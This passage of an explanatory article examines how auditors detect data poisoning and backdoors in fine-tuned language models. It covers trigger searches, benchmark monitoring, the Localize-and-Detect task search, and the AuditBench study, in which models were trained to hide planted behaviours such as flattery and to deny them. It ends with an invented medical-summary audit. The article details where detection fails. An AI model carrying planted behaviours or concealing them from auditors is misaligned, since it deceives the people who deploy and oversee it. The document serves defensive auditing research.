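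But the experimenters put the planted trigger on the list themselves, so their result measures how often an auditor would recognize the trigger after trying it and doesn't account for the chance that the auditor would never try it. The Llama 3 models have vocabularies of about 128,000 tokens, so a random sample of 24,000 would include a given token less than a fifth of the time.

An auditor could close that gap for single tokens by testing the entire vocabulary. At 150 prompts per token, this would take about 19 million prompts for each position. There are more than 16 billion token pairs, so the same method could not cover even two-token phrases.

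Ranking first doesn't always identify the trigger, either. In one Qwen3-4B model, trained to label harmful requests as safe, the planted trigger ranked first, but 97 percent of the random candidates also changed the label, so an auditor would have had no reason to single it out. In another Qwen3-4B model, trained to comply with harmful requests, its planted trigger ranked only 345th.

Many of the false leads were jailbreaks, strings that make a model misbehave whether or not anyone has planted a trigger. Hughes and colleagues also used the model's gradients to adjust a short string until it brought out the behavior. These searches found jailbreaks but never recovered the planted trigger.

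To tell triggers from jailbreaks, they examined how each candidate affects the link between a model's weights and its tendency to refuse. They first computed a number $B$ for how strongly the model's internal state represents refusal. They then measured how sensitively the effect of the weights $\theta$ on $B$ depends on the input $x$:

$$\sigma_1(x) = \left\lVert \frac{\partial^2 B}{\partial\theta\,\partial x} \right\rVert, \qquad \rho(c) = \frac{\sigma_1(x \text{ with candidate } c)}{\sigma_1(x \text{ without it})}$$

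A low $\rho$ suggests that the candidate bypasses the usual refusal mechanism. For sentiment attacks, the calculation uses the internal direction for that behavior instead of refusal. Nearly all the planted triggers had a low $\rho$ and a high attack success rate, while most jailbreaks had a higher $\rho$. The paper gives no counts for this filter and sets the cutoff at 0.70 in one place and 0.80 in another, so the false alarm rate is unclear.

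An auditor may not need the exact trigger if similar phrases also set off the planted behaviour. When the experimenters trained Llama-3.1-8B to show the behaviour in response to various phrases for Joe Biden, the names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama also triggered it, in some cases 97 percent of the time. Testing one or two members of many broad categories could therefore reveal some attacks that a search for the exact trigger would miss.

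### Can a benchmark score reveal tampering?

Hughes and colleagues also compared poisoned models with matched clean models on four public benchmarks. For each kind of attack, average accuracy stayed within about 2.5 percentage points of the clean models'. Scores on ARC, HellaSwag and Winogrande changed little, but TruthfulQA scores moved by up to 10 points. Attacks on refusal lowered them, while attacks that planted negative opinions raised them.

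They conclude that a defender can detect tampering through basic monitoring of benchmark scores. However, the 10-point shift is a difference from a matched clean model, which the auditor in their scenario doesn't have. That auditor might see a TruthfulQA score of 51 percent and have no way to tell whether it should have been 43.

Comparing the fine-tuned model's score with the base model's might not help, because ordinary fine-tuning can also change the score and hide the poison's effect, as it did in one of Tian and Rizoiu's MMLU tests.

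A simple detection rule is harder to write because different attacks move TruthfulQA scores in opposite directions. An auditor who looked only for falling scores would miss the planted opinions, and the average change across several kinds of attack could be near zero. The claim that a change in score can reveal poisoning is more plausible for a developer who regularly fine-tunes the same model on trusted data and can see how much the score normally varies.

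Testing directly for the suspected behavior can be more informative. Even without the trigger, Llama-3.1-8B complied with 23 percent of harmful requests and Gemma-3-12B with 45 percent after the strongest attacks on refusal. An auditor could measure this without a clean model for comparison and reject both models as unsafe. The auditor still wouldn't know whether poisoning was the cause, since careless fine-tuning might also weaken refusals.

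### Searching a list of possible tasks

Some attacks have no trigger phrase to recover. In the PoisonForge attacks, for example, planted content appears whenever the user requests a certain kind of writing. Sun and colleagues built Localize-and-Detect for an auditor who has a list of tasks an attacker might have chosen. The first stage compares the suspect model's token probabilities with the base model's to find the tasks where they differ most.

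The list contains 141 tasks with up to 30 prompts each. For each prompt, the base model generates up to 64 tokens of an answer. The auditor then runs both models on the same prompt and partial answer, and records the probabilities each assigns to the next token at every position. Because the text is identical, any difference in these probabilities comes from fine-tuning.

If the suspect model gives token $w$ a probability of $p_w$ and the base model gives it $q_w$, the Jensen–Shannon divergence at that position is

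$$D = \frac{1}{2}\sum_w p_w \log\frac{p_w}{m_w} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_w q_w \log\frac{q_w}{m_w}, \qquad m_w = \frac{p_w+q_w}{2}$$

The Jensen–Shannon divergence between two models' token probabilities is 0 when the models agree completely and, with natural logarithms, at most about 0.69. If only two tokens are possible, and one model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 while the other gives each 0.5, the divergence is about 0.10.

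Averaging over the $T_x$ positions in each answer and over all the prompts $P_r$ for task $r$ gives the task's score:

$$S_A(r) = \frac{1}{|P_r|}\sum_{x \in P_r}\frac{1}{T_x}\sum_{t=1}^{T_x} D_t(x)$$

Because honest training also changes a model, the three tasks with the highest scores go to a second stage, which looks at what the model writes:

1. Sample three answers per prompt from each model, or up to 90 answers per task.
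2. List every sequence of one to six words in the suspect model's answers.
3. Discard any sequence that occurs in the base model's answers or in fewer than three of the suspect's. The sequence must also contain a meaningful word that appears in neither the prompt nor any of the base model's answers.
4. Find the remaining sequence that occurs in the largest share of the suspect's answers.
5. Flag the model if that share is at least 60 percent, which is 54 of 90 answers.

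For a task $r$ and the sequences $c$ that survive the third step, the score is

$$S_B(r) = \max_c \frac{\text{number of answers that contain } c}{\text{number of answers}}$$

In one test, Sun and colleagues trained a model to mention Guatemala whenever it wrote a short verse. The word appeared in 87 percent of the sampled verses (about 78 of 90) and in none of the base model's. The method therefore flagged the model and returned "guatemala" as the suspicious content, although it had not been given the task or the word in advance.

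### How often the task search succeeds

Sun and colleagues tested the method on 108 poisoned versions of Llama-3.1-8B. They fine-tuned each on 1,000 clean examples and 10, 30 or 50 poisoned ones, varying the target task and the planted content. They called an attack successful if the planted content appeared in at least 60 percent of answers on the target task, and 53 attacks met that standard.

| Result | All 108 models | The 53 successful attacks |
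|---|---|---|
| Target task among the top three | 73 | 49 |
| Planted content detected when the auditor is given the target task | 64 | 49 |
| Target task named by the complete method | 56 | 45 |

The complete method named the wrong task for one model and passed the other 51 as clean. Most of those 51 attacks had largely failed, and the method missed only eight successful attacks. However, an attack that plants its content in half of the answers could still do harm, and the 60 percent threshold might let it pass.

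The target task ranked first in only 12 of the 108 models. In the other 96, one of two unpoisoned question-writing tasks came first. The models had trained on one of these, which was writing yes-or-no questions. The other ranked high in clean models even though it wasn't in the training data. An auditor who examined only the top-ranked task would have missed most of the poisoned models.

The second stage can fail even when an attack is very effective. One model mentioned "birds" in 92 percent of its verses, but the method discarded the word because the base model also wrote about birds. The method can also miss planted content that varies from answer to answer, though it detected some models with such content through a side effect. For instance, a model trained to name Central American countries used the word "shiny" in 74 percent of its verses, apparently because it had learned the word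 from three of its ten poisoned examples.

The complete method flagged one of 30 clean models, and flagged the same one both times the experimenters repeated the sampling. That model had learned to write "make sure" when summarizing dialogues. In a separate set of 48 clean models, the method flagged one or two, depending on the sampling. One of these had learned to use "record" in nearly every answer on a task in its training data, and an investigator can't tell from the answers alone whether such a word was planted.

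These false alarm rates are approximate. One flag in 30 is consistent with a true rate as high as 17 percent, and Sun and colleagues designed some of the filtering rules after examining false alarms on the same clean models. After finalising the rules, they trained six more clean models, which produced no false alarms.

The second stage relies heavily on the comparison with the base model to avoid false positives. Without it, the second stage detected the planted content in 107 of the 108 poisoned models when given the target task, but it also flagged tests on 28 of the 30 clean models. Clean models also repeat phrases that are normal for a task, and these can be filtered out using the base model's answers.

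Narrowing the list of tasks also matters. When the experimenters skipped the first stage and searched all 141 tasks, they flagged 21 of the 30 clean models. They named the right task for only 16 poisoned models, against 55 with the three-task shortlist on the same answers. The full search took about 31 times as much computing time.

Access to the models' internal states did not improve the shortlist when the experimenters compared those states with the base model's. Ranking tasks by changes in hidden states put the target task in the top three for 25 of the 108 models, and ranking by changes in attention did so for 29, compared with 73 for token probabilities. When the experimenters instead compared internal states with those of clean fine-tuned models, the target task made the top three for all 108, but this required a clean model trained on the target task.

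### When the list or the probe doesn't fit

The method depends on having the attacker's task on the list. When Sun and colleagues removed that task, the method classified 100 of the 108 poisoned models as clean. It named the wrong task for the other eight, but it returned the planted content or a recognizable part of it for all eight, because those models also produced the content on other tasks. An auditor who read the returned words would still have had a useful lead.

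Probing can miss a target task even when it is on the list. The experimenters tested 16 models from the earlier PoisonForge work whose target task was either extreme summarization or explaining health facts. The target task ranked in the top three for only one model. Six of these attacks were successful, and the complete method named the right task for one.

The method also identifies the target task less often when the model is fine-tuned on more clean tasks. For 12 of the poisoned models, the experimenters replaced the clean examples from 20 tasks with clean examples from 40 or 100. Most of the attacks still worked, but the method identified the target task in only two models with 40 clean tasks and one with 100, compared with eight with 20. The clean fine-tuning had changed the models' behaviour on so many other tasks that the poisoned one no longer stood out.

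Shortlisting ten tasks for the second stage instead of three brought the number back to eight in both cases. But with the original 20 training tasks, the longer shortlist reduced the number from eight to six and caused a false alarm on one of three clean models. An auditor usually doesn't know how many training tasks the developer used, so they can't tell in advance which shortlist length will work best.

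The prompts in the main test also used the same instructions as the training data. When the experimenters reworded the instructions, the median attack success rate fell from 59 to 47 percent, and the method identified the right task for 34 of the 108 models, down from 55. An auditor would probably have to write their own instructions, so the lower figures may be more realistic.

On Qwen2.5-7B, another model family, the method named the right task for 61 of 108 poisoned models, which is similar to its result on Llama. But it named the wrong task for 20, compared with one for Llama, and in 19 of those 20 cases it named the same harmless dialogue task. The method correctly flagged these 20 models as poisoned, but it would have led an investigator to examine the wrong task.

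The first stage can also help locate virtual prompt injection. In one experiment, which used 47 groups of prompts instead of tasks, it ranked the kind of request the attack targeted first for all four poisoned models. In another, with 14 groups, it did so for six of seven poisoned models and none of eight clean ones. These experiments tested only the ranking, so they don't show whether the second stage would have recognized the planted behaviour.

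A probe designed for one kind of attack may be useless against another. Sun and colleagues ran an existing trigger scanner on four models with trigger phrases and 18 with poisoned tasks. It flagged two of the four trigger models and none of the 18. The scanner extracted fragments of the planted content from all 18, but it was searching for a phrase that switched the behavior on, and these models had none.

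Attackers can also adapt to probes they know about, so passing a test is weaker evidence of safety if the attacker could have studied it.

### Quality scores on the same poisoned models

Sun and colleagues also compared the quality of some of these models' answers on the target task. This test favors a metric-based audit because every prompt comes from the poisoned task, so prompts from other tasks don't dilute the average.

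They trained a matched clean model for each of 18 models with planted names. Two LLM judges then graded the models' answers to 82 to 100 new prompts per task, without being told which model wrote each answer. Answers scored 2 for doing the task adequately, 1 for doing it partly and 0 for failing. The judges were instructed not to penalize an unexpected name or added sentence unless it kept the answer from doing the task.

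| Target task | Median change from the matched clean model, on a scale of 0 to 2 |
|---|---|
| Short verse | −0.04 |
| Dialogue | −0.37 |
| Long narrative | +0.63 |

Poisoning hardly changed the quality of the verses, as graded by the main judge, although the median attack success rate across all 36 verse models in the main experiment was 78 percent. The base model's average grade was 1.91, and the clean fine-tuned models scored 0.81 to 0.89 lower, so ordinary fine-tuning accounted for nearly all of the decline from the base model.

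On long narratives, the poisoned models scored higher than the clean ones, so an auditor who chose the model with the better score would have chosen a poisoned one. The clean models had been trained on reference summaries and wrote until they reached the output limit on every test prompt. The poisoned examples had fluent answers that ended normally, which the judges rewarded.

Only the dialogue task showed the expected loss, and that result was fragile. The two judges gave the same grade to only 46 percent of the answers, although they rarely differed by more than one point. In a larger run with other kinds of planted content, the first judge found a decline on dialogue for planted years and animals, but the second found an improvement.

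The instruction to ignore unexpected names made the judges less likely to notice the attack. Telling them to look for recurring names would have improved their chances, but it would also have made the audit a targeted probe.

### Exploring without a particular suspicion

An auditor may have no subject, behavior or task in mind. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested in *AuditBench* whether an AI agent could still find a planted behavior by questioning a model. They built 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B with 14 planted behaviors among them, such as flattering the user, opposing AI regulation or secretly favoring one country.

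The researchers planted each behavior in two ways. They trained some models on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and others on 40,000 documents that described a fictional model with the behavior. These datasets are far larger than the 10 to 50 poisoned examples in the task experiments, so the results may not apply to models poisoned with fewer examples.

At first, many of the models readily described their hidden behavior when asked, so the experimenters trained them further not to reveal it. One method used only examples of answers that did not reveal the behavior, and the other, KTO, also penalized answers that did. Both methods sharply reduced how often the models revealed it, especially KTO. Asking a model whether it has a hidden behavior can therefore help an auditor, but a denial is weak evidence that it has none.

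The investigating agent was Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. It could write system prompts, send messages and hold long conversations, and some versions had one additional tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, the agent had to give ten guesses about the hidden behavior. An LLM classifier counted the audit as successful if any of the ten was right. The experimenters ran each version of the agent 16 times on every model.

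| Tool added to ordinary chat | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Many raw texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Many prompts that make the model write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Many answers whose opening words the auditor supplies | 51.6% |
| Summaries of conversations collected by Petri, another auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Changing the model's internal states to encourage honesty | 22.3% |

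In each of the three best tools, a separate model wrote varied prompts and returned all the answers together. When the agent had to write such prompts itself, it succeeded 34.5 to 35.0 percent of the time, no better than with ordinary chat. The variety and number of prompts therefore seem to matter more than the unusual format.

Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool could produce good evidence without helping the agent. Some agents rarely used the tool. Others had trouble separating important clues from noise, or saw the right clues and still drew the wrong conclusion. An auditor who measures only whether a tool produces relevant text may therefore overestimate how many faults it will help find.

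The average success rates also hide large differences between behaviors. The basic agent found the animal welfare behavior in 60 of 64 audits, but the tendency to defer to users in only 17. With the Petri summaries, the counts were 37 and 41. Trying a second kind of audit may therefore be more useful than repeating the first, even if the second has a lower average success rate.

The results also depended on how the experimenters had planted the behavior. On models trained on documents, the best tool succeeded in 86.6 percent of audits after the first type of training against confessions and 82.6 percent after KTO. On models trained on example conversations, it helped much less, and most of the benefit disappeared after KTO. Poisoned fine-tuning data usually consists of example answers, so the models trained on conversations, which were harder to audit, are probably more relevant to an auditor.

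Even in this experiment, the agent's instructions to identify a planted behavior revealed that there was one. All 56 models had one, so the results include no false alarm rate. An agent with the same instructions would presumably also produce ten guesses about a clean model. An auditor would have to test each guess with new prompts and compare the answers with those of the base model or, if possible, a matched clean model.

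## Choosing and combining checks: a worked audit

A company that receives a model from a supplier doesn't know in advance what an audit should find, unlike the researchers in these experiments. In the invented case below, a supplier delivers a fine-tuned model that summarizes medical notes. The company can run this model and its base model, and it has an archive of notes with summaries written by clinicians, but it has no training data and no matched clean model. All the numbers are illustrative.

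Before running any test, the company writes down which results would stop the release and which would only lead to another test. Otherwise it could easily explain away an awkward result or treat an odd one as proof of poisoning.

### Overlap and length by kind of note

The company samples 200 notes of each of five kinds and asks both models to summarize each one in no more than 120 words. Each cell shows the base model's result, then the fine-tuned model's.

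| Kind of note | ROUGE-L | Median words |
|---|---|---|
| Discharge notes | 27 → 35 | 118 → 104 |
| Clinic letters | 26 → 34 | 115 → 101 |
| Referrals | 28 → 36 | 112 → 99 |
| Medication reviews | 29 → 36 | 117 → 106 |
| Radiology reports | 30 → 27 | 96 → 31 |

The company would stop the release if more than 1 percent of the summaries were empty or reached the output limit, because such a model would be unusable whatever the cause. No summary was empty or reached the limit. In four of the five groups, overlap rose by 7 or 8 points, as it might after training on unpoisoned clinical summaries.

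The radiology summaries need a further test because they have shrunk to a third of their former length. The supplier may have trained the model on the one-line conclusions that radiologists write at the end of a report. When the company asks the model for every finding, the median length rises to 88 words. The model can still write full summaries, so the change looks stylistic.

### Errors in individual claims

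Next, an LLM judge compares each summary with its note. Clinicians verify every fault the judge flags and check a random sample of what it passed to estimate how many faults it misses. They count four kinds of fault: contradicted statements, unsupported statements, missing diagnoses and missing treatments.

In the medication reviews, 34 notes have an unsupported statement only in the fine-tuned model's summary, and 11 only in the base model's. If the two models were equally prone to this fault, the probability of a split at least this uneven (the p-value) would be about 0.1 percent.

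But the company has made 20 comparisons, one for each fault in each kind of note. If the models were equally good and the comparisons independent, at least one p-value would fall below 0.05 about 64 percent of the time. Holm's method corrects for this:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with 0.05/20, the next with 0.05/19, and so on.
3. Stop at the first one that exceeds its limit, and treat that result and all the larger ones as unproven.

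| Comparison | p-value | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiology, missing diagnoses | 0.0001 | 0.0025 | Passes |
| Medication reviews, unsupported statements | 0.001 | 0.0026 | Passes |
| Referrals, missing treatments | 0.012 | 0.0028 | Unproven |
| Discharge notes, contradicted statements | 0.03 | Not needed | Unproven |

Holm's method keeps the chance of any false finding at or below 5 percent, even when the comparisons are related. It can miss real differences, so the company should test the referrals again on new notes. It also guards only against differences that arise by chance. Harmless fine-tuning can cause a real difference that easily reaches significance, as it probably did in radiology.

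The company had planned to stop the release at this point if dangerous dosing errors became more common. They didn't, so it reads the 34 unsupported statements from the medication reviews. Seventeen suggest changing the patient's blood thinner, though no note mentions such a change, and 14 of those name the same product, Brand X. Scattered errors would have pointed to ordinary hallucination, which fine-tuning on new facts can increase, but a repeated error calls for a further test. Training data that nobody tampered with could also have taught the model this error.

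### A blinded review

Two clinicians read 30 pairs of summaries for each kind of note, without knowing which model wrote which. In nine pairs they find a serious fault only in the fine-tuned model's summary, and in four pairs only in the base model's. Chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about 27 percent of the time, so the review can't show that the fine-tuned model is worse.

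The small sample explains this. Only about one medication review in eight concerns a blood thinner, so the clinicians probably saw about four such notes. Three of the nine faults involve Brand X, but a reader might not notice a pattern in three summaries among 150 pairs.

Four of the nine faults are radiology summaries that leave out a finding the patient's doctor should follow up. The company had agreed to stop the release for any kind of note with an omission likely to injure a patient. It therefore withholds radiology summaries until it has tested the new prompt, even though the cause is probably not malicious.

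The clinicians also guess which model wrote each summary. They do no better than chance except in radiology, where they can recognize the model by its short summaries. Their judgments there could reflect suspicion of the model as well as the quality of the summaries, so a colleague who hasn't seen the pairs checks the four omissions against the reports.

### Probes on the groups that changed most

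The company then divides the notes by subject into 60 narrower groups, such as medication reviews for patients on blood thinners. It applies the method from Localize-and-Detect, which ranks groups by the change in token probabilities and searches the top three for phrases that recur only in the fine-tuned model's answers. Sun and colleagues tested the method on general writing tasks, so its accuracy on medical notes is unknown.

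Two of the three groups exceed the 60 percent threshold. The word "impression" appears in 71 of 90 chest X-ray summaries, and Brand X in 63 of 90 summaries for patients on blood thinners. The base model never uses either term. Radiologists commonly put their conclusions under the heading "Impression", so house style is a good explanation for the first alarm, but it doesn't explain why a summary would recommend a product.

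A person needs to read the whole list of recurring phrases. Among 72 Llama models in which Sun and colleagues had planted a fixed name or sentence, the method's top suggestion matched the full planted content in only 12, while a list of ten candidates contained it in 25.

The company confirms the Brand X finding with notes that weren't used to discover it. The fine-tuned model recommends Brand X when summarizing 68 of 100 medication reviews for patients on blood thinners and none of 100 other medication reviews. The base model never recommends it. The company stops the release because a summary must not add treatment advice that isn't in the note.

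The company still can't say that anyone poisoned the model. The supplier may have used notes from a hospital that had switched its patients to Brand X, and the model may have learned the pattern from accurate summaries. The company would need the supplier's records to find out.

### What an alarm is worth

Suppose a company uses Localize-and-Detect to screen 10,000 models, of which 100 are poisoned. The method named the target task in 45 of 53 successful attacks on Llama and flagged 1 of 30 clean models. At those rates, it would catch about 85 of the poisoned models and wrongly flag about 330 of the 9,900 clean ones. Only about one in five of the 415 alarms would be real.

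The same calculation in odds shows how the answer depends on the starting assumption:

$$\text{odds after an alarm} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{45/53}{1/30} \approx \text{odds before} \times 25.5$$

The alarm raises starting odds of 1 to 99 to about 0.26 to 1, a probability of 20 percent. If earlier checks had already raised the probability of poisoning to 20 percent, the same alarm would raise it to 86 percent. This second calculation assumes the checks go wrong independently. In the invented audit they might not, because training notes from a hospital that favors Brand X would produce both the unsupported statements and the recurring phrase.

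If the method doesn't detect poisoning, the probability that the model is poisoned falls from 1 percent to about 0.16 percent. This estimate applies only to successful attacks of the kind that Sun and colleagues tested. A negative result does little to rule out other attacks, such as those that use trigger phrases.

The false alarm rate is the least certain number in the calculation. One alarm among 30 clean models gives an exact 95 percent interval of 0.08 to 17 percent. If the true rate were 17 percent, 30 clean models would produce at most one alarm only 2.5 percent of the time, and if it were 0.08 percent, they would produce at least one equally rarely.

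| True false alarm rate | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|
| 0.08% | 91% |
| 3.3% (1 in 30) | 20% |
| 17% | 5% |

The share of attacks caught matters much less. Across its interval, from about 72 to 93 percent, the share of alarms that are real rises only from 18 to 22 percent.

The method also flagged one of a separate set of 48 clean models, in two of the three runs, which brings the total to 2 false alarms in 78 models. The interval for the false-alarm rate narrows to between 0.3 and 9 percent, but real alarms could still make up anywhere from about 9 to 73 percent of all alarms. Showing with 95 percent confidence that the false-alarm rate is below 1 percent would take about 300 clean models with no false alarms.

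### Why searching everything costs more than computer time

Probing all 141 tasks increases GPU time 31-fold, and this search flagged 21 of the 30 clean models. If 1 model in 100 is poisoned, only about one alarm in 70 would be real at that false alarm rate, even if the search caught every poisoned model.

Multiple testing explains much of this. If the tasks were independent, a false alarm rate of 0.85 percent per task would flag 70 percent of clean models across 141 tasks. Across three tasks, the same rate would flag 2.5 percent, close to the 1 in 30 that Sun and colleagues observed.

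The extra computing is manageable. Generating the suspect model's 90 answers for one task took 2.27 minutes on an H100 graphics processor. At that rate, three tasks would take about 7 minutes and 141 would take about 5.3 hours. The greater burden is the staff time needed to investigate the alarms.

Lengthening the shortlist from three tasks to ten had the same drawback on a smaller scale. The method shortlisted and detected 64 of the 108 target tasks instead of 56, but it flagged three of eight clean models instead of none.

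Longer answers were a better use of the time. When Sun and colleagues gave the method the target task and doubled the output limit to 1,024 tokens, it detected 69 poisoned models instead of 64, with no false alarms in 70 tests on clean models. Most of the gain came from long narratives, where each planted name is a small part of the answer.

### Comparing the checks

The costs in this table are rough estimates for the invented company.

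| Check | What it needs | Cost | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File hash and training records | The supplier's cooperation | A few hours | A substituted file; a suspicious data source | Poison that the supplier overlooked or hid |
| Overlap by kind of note | Reference summaries; the base model | 2 hours of computing | Broad decline; stock or empty answers | A few wrong words; rare behavior |
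| Length by kind of note | The base model | Almost nothing extra | Padding; endless output | False content of normal length |
| Claim-level errors | The notes; an LLM judge; clinicians | 40 hours of clinicians' time | Repeated falsehoods in the sampled notes | Slanted emphasis; behavior outside the sample |
| Blinded review | Specialists; a comparison model | 30 hours of specialists' time | Serious faults that nobody thought to measure | Faults too rare for a small sample |
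| Phrase search on a shortlist | Token probabilities; the base model; a list of tasks | A day of preparation; an hour of computing | Content that recurs on a listed task | Varied wording; unlisted tasks; trigger phrases |
| Direct probe on new notes | A specific suspicion | A few hours | The suspected behavior and how often it occurs | Everything else |
| Trigger search | The weights; a suspected behavior | Days of computing | Some short triggers | Long triggers; unsuspected behavior |

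The phrase search missed one attack that Sun and colleagues tested, in which the model rotated among five names for the same target. More than 60 percent of its answers contained at least one of these names, but no single name appeared that often, so the search did not flag the model.

The base model can also be a poor reference. If it were poisoned too, it might recommend Brand X itself, and the phrase search would discard the name as normal.

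The hypothetical company never searched for triggers because it did not suspect any behavior that depended on an odd phrase. Its audit found one fault but did not rule out others. If the supplier sends a corrected model, the company will need to repeat the broad checks as well as the Brand X probe.

### What official guidance asks for

The main recent guidance for organizations that accept outside models recommends both behavioral tests and provenance records, but does not specify which tests to use.

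The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* dates from January 31, 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Adoption of design requirements in AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*. The code is voluntary, but businesses that choose to comply must meet the provisions marked as required, according to the National Law Review's *UK Publishes AI Cyber Security Code of Practice and Implementation Guide*. Under the code, organizations must re-run evaluations on any released model they intend to use, and whoever operates the system must test it before deployment. The code also recommends using independent security testers, and treating a major update as a new model and testing it again.

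A company could meet the first of those requirements by rerunning the benchmarks the supplier advertised. Judging by the benchmark experiments, it might then approve a model with a planted recommendation.

The code requires developers to release cryptographic hashes, which are short strings that change if anyone alters the file. Developers must also document where they obtained public training data. The code notes that they are likely to discover poison only after training, "if at all". An operator who chooses a poorly documented model must justify the choice in writing, assess the risk and add safeguards.

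Cyber security agencies from eight countries give similar advice in NCSC New Zealand's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations*. The Australian Signals Directorate (2025) first published this joint guidance in October of that year and updated it in March 2026. The agencies recommend testing a model at the start and periodically afterward to confirm that it behaves as expected. They also advise organizations to require an AI bill of materials, which lists a system's components and where they came from.

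The agencies point out two weaknesses in these safeguards. A matching hash shows that the file is the one the publisher released, but it does not rule out changes made before publication. A comparison with earlier results is invalid if someone has poisoned the reference data.

ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2026) closely follows the UK code, setting baseline requirements under the same 13 principles, including those on supply chains, documentation and testing. ETSI adopted the standard in December 2025 and gave national bodies until September 30, 2026, to publish it and withdraw any conflicting standards.

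The G7 countries' May 2026 guidance focuses on records and calls for a description of how developers produced each model's weights and where the datasets came from, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Cyber Agencies Issue New SBOMs for AI Guidance*. The law firm Morgan Lewis says in *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) that these records supplement any component lists that organizations already keep for ordinary software.

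To find out why its model recommends Brand X, the invented company needs to know where the fine-tuning examples came from. The UK code recommends, but does not require, that developers document those sources and share the record with the organizations that use their models. A buyer who wants the record should therefore require it in the contract, along with the right to audit the supplier, which the eight countries' agencies also suggest.
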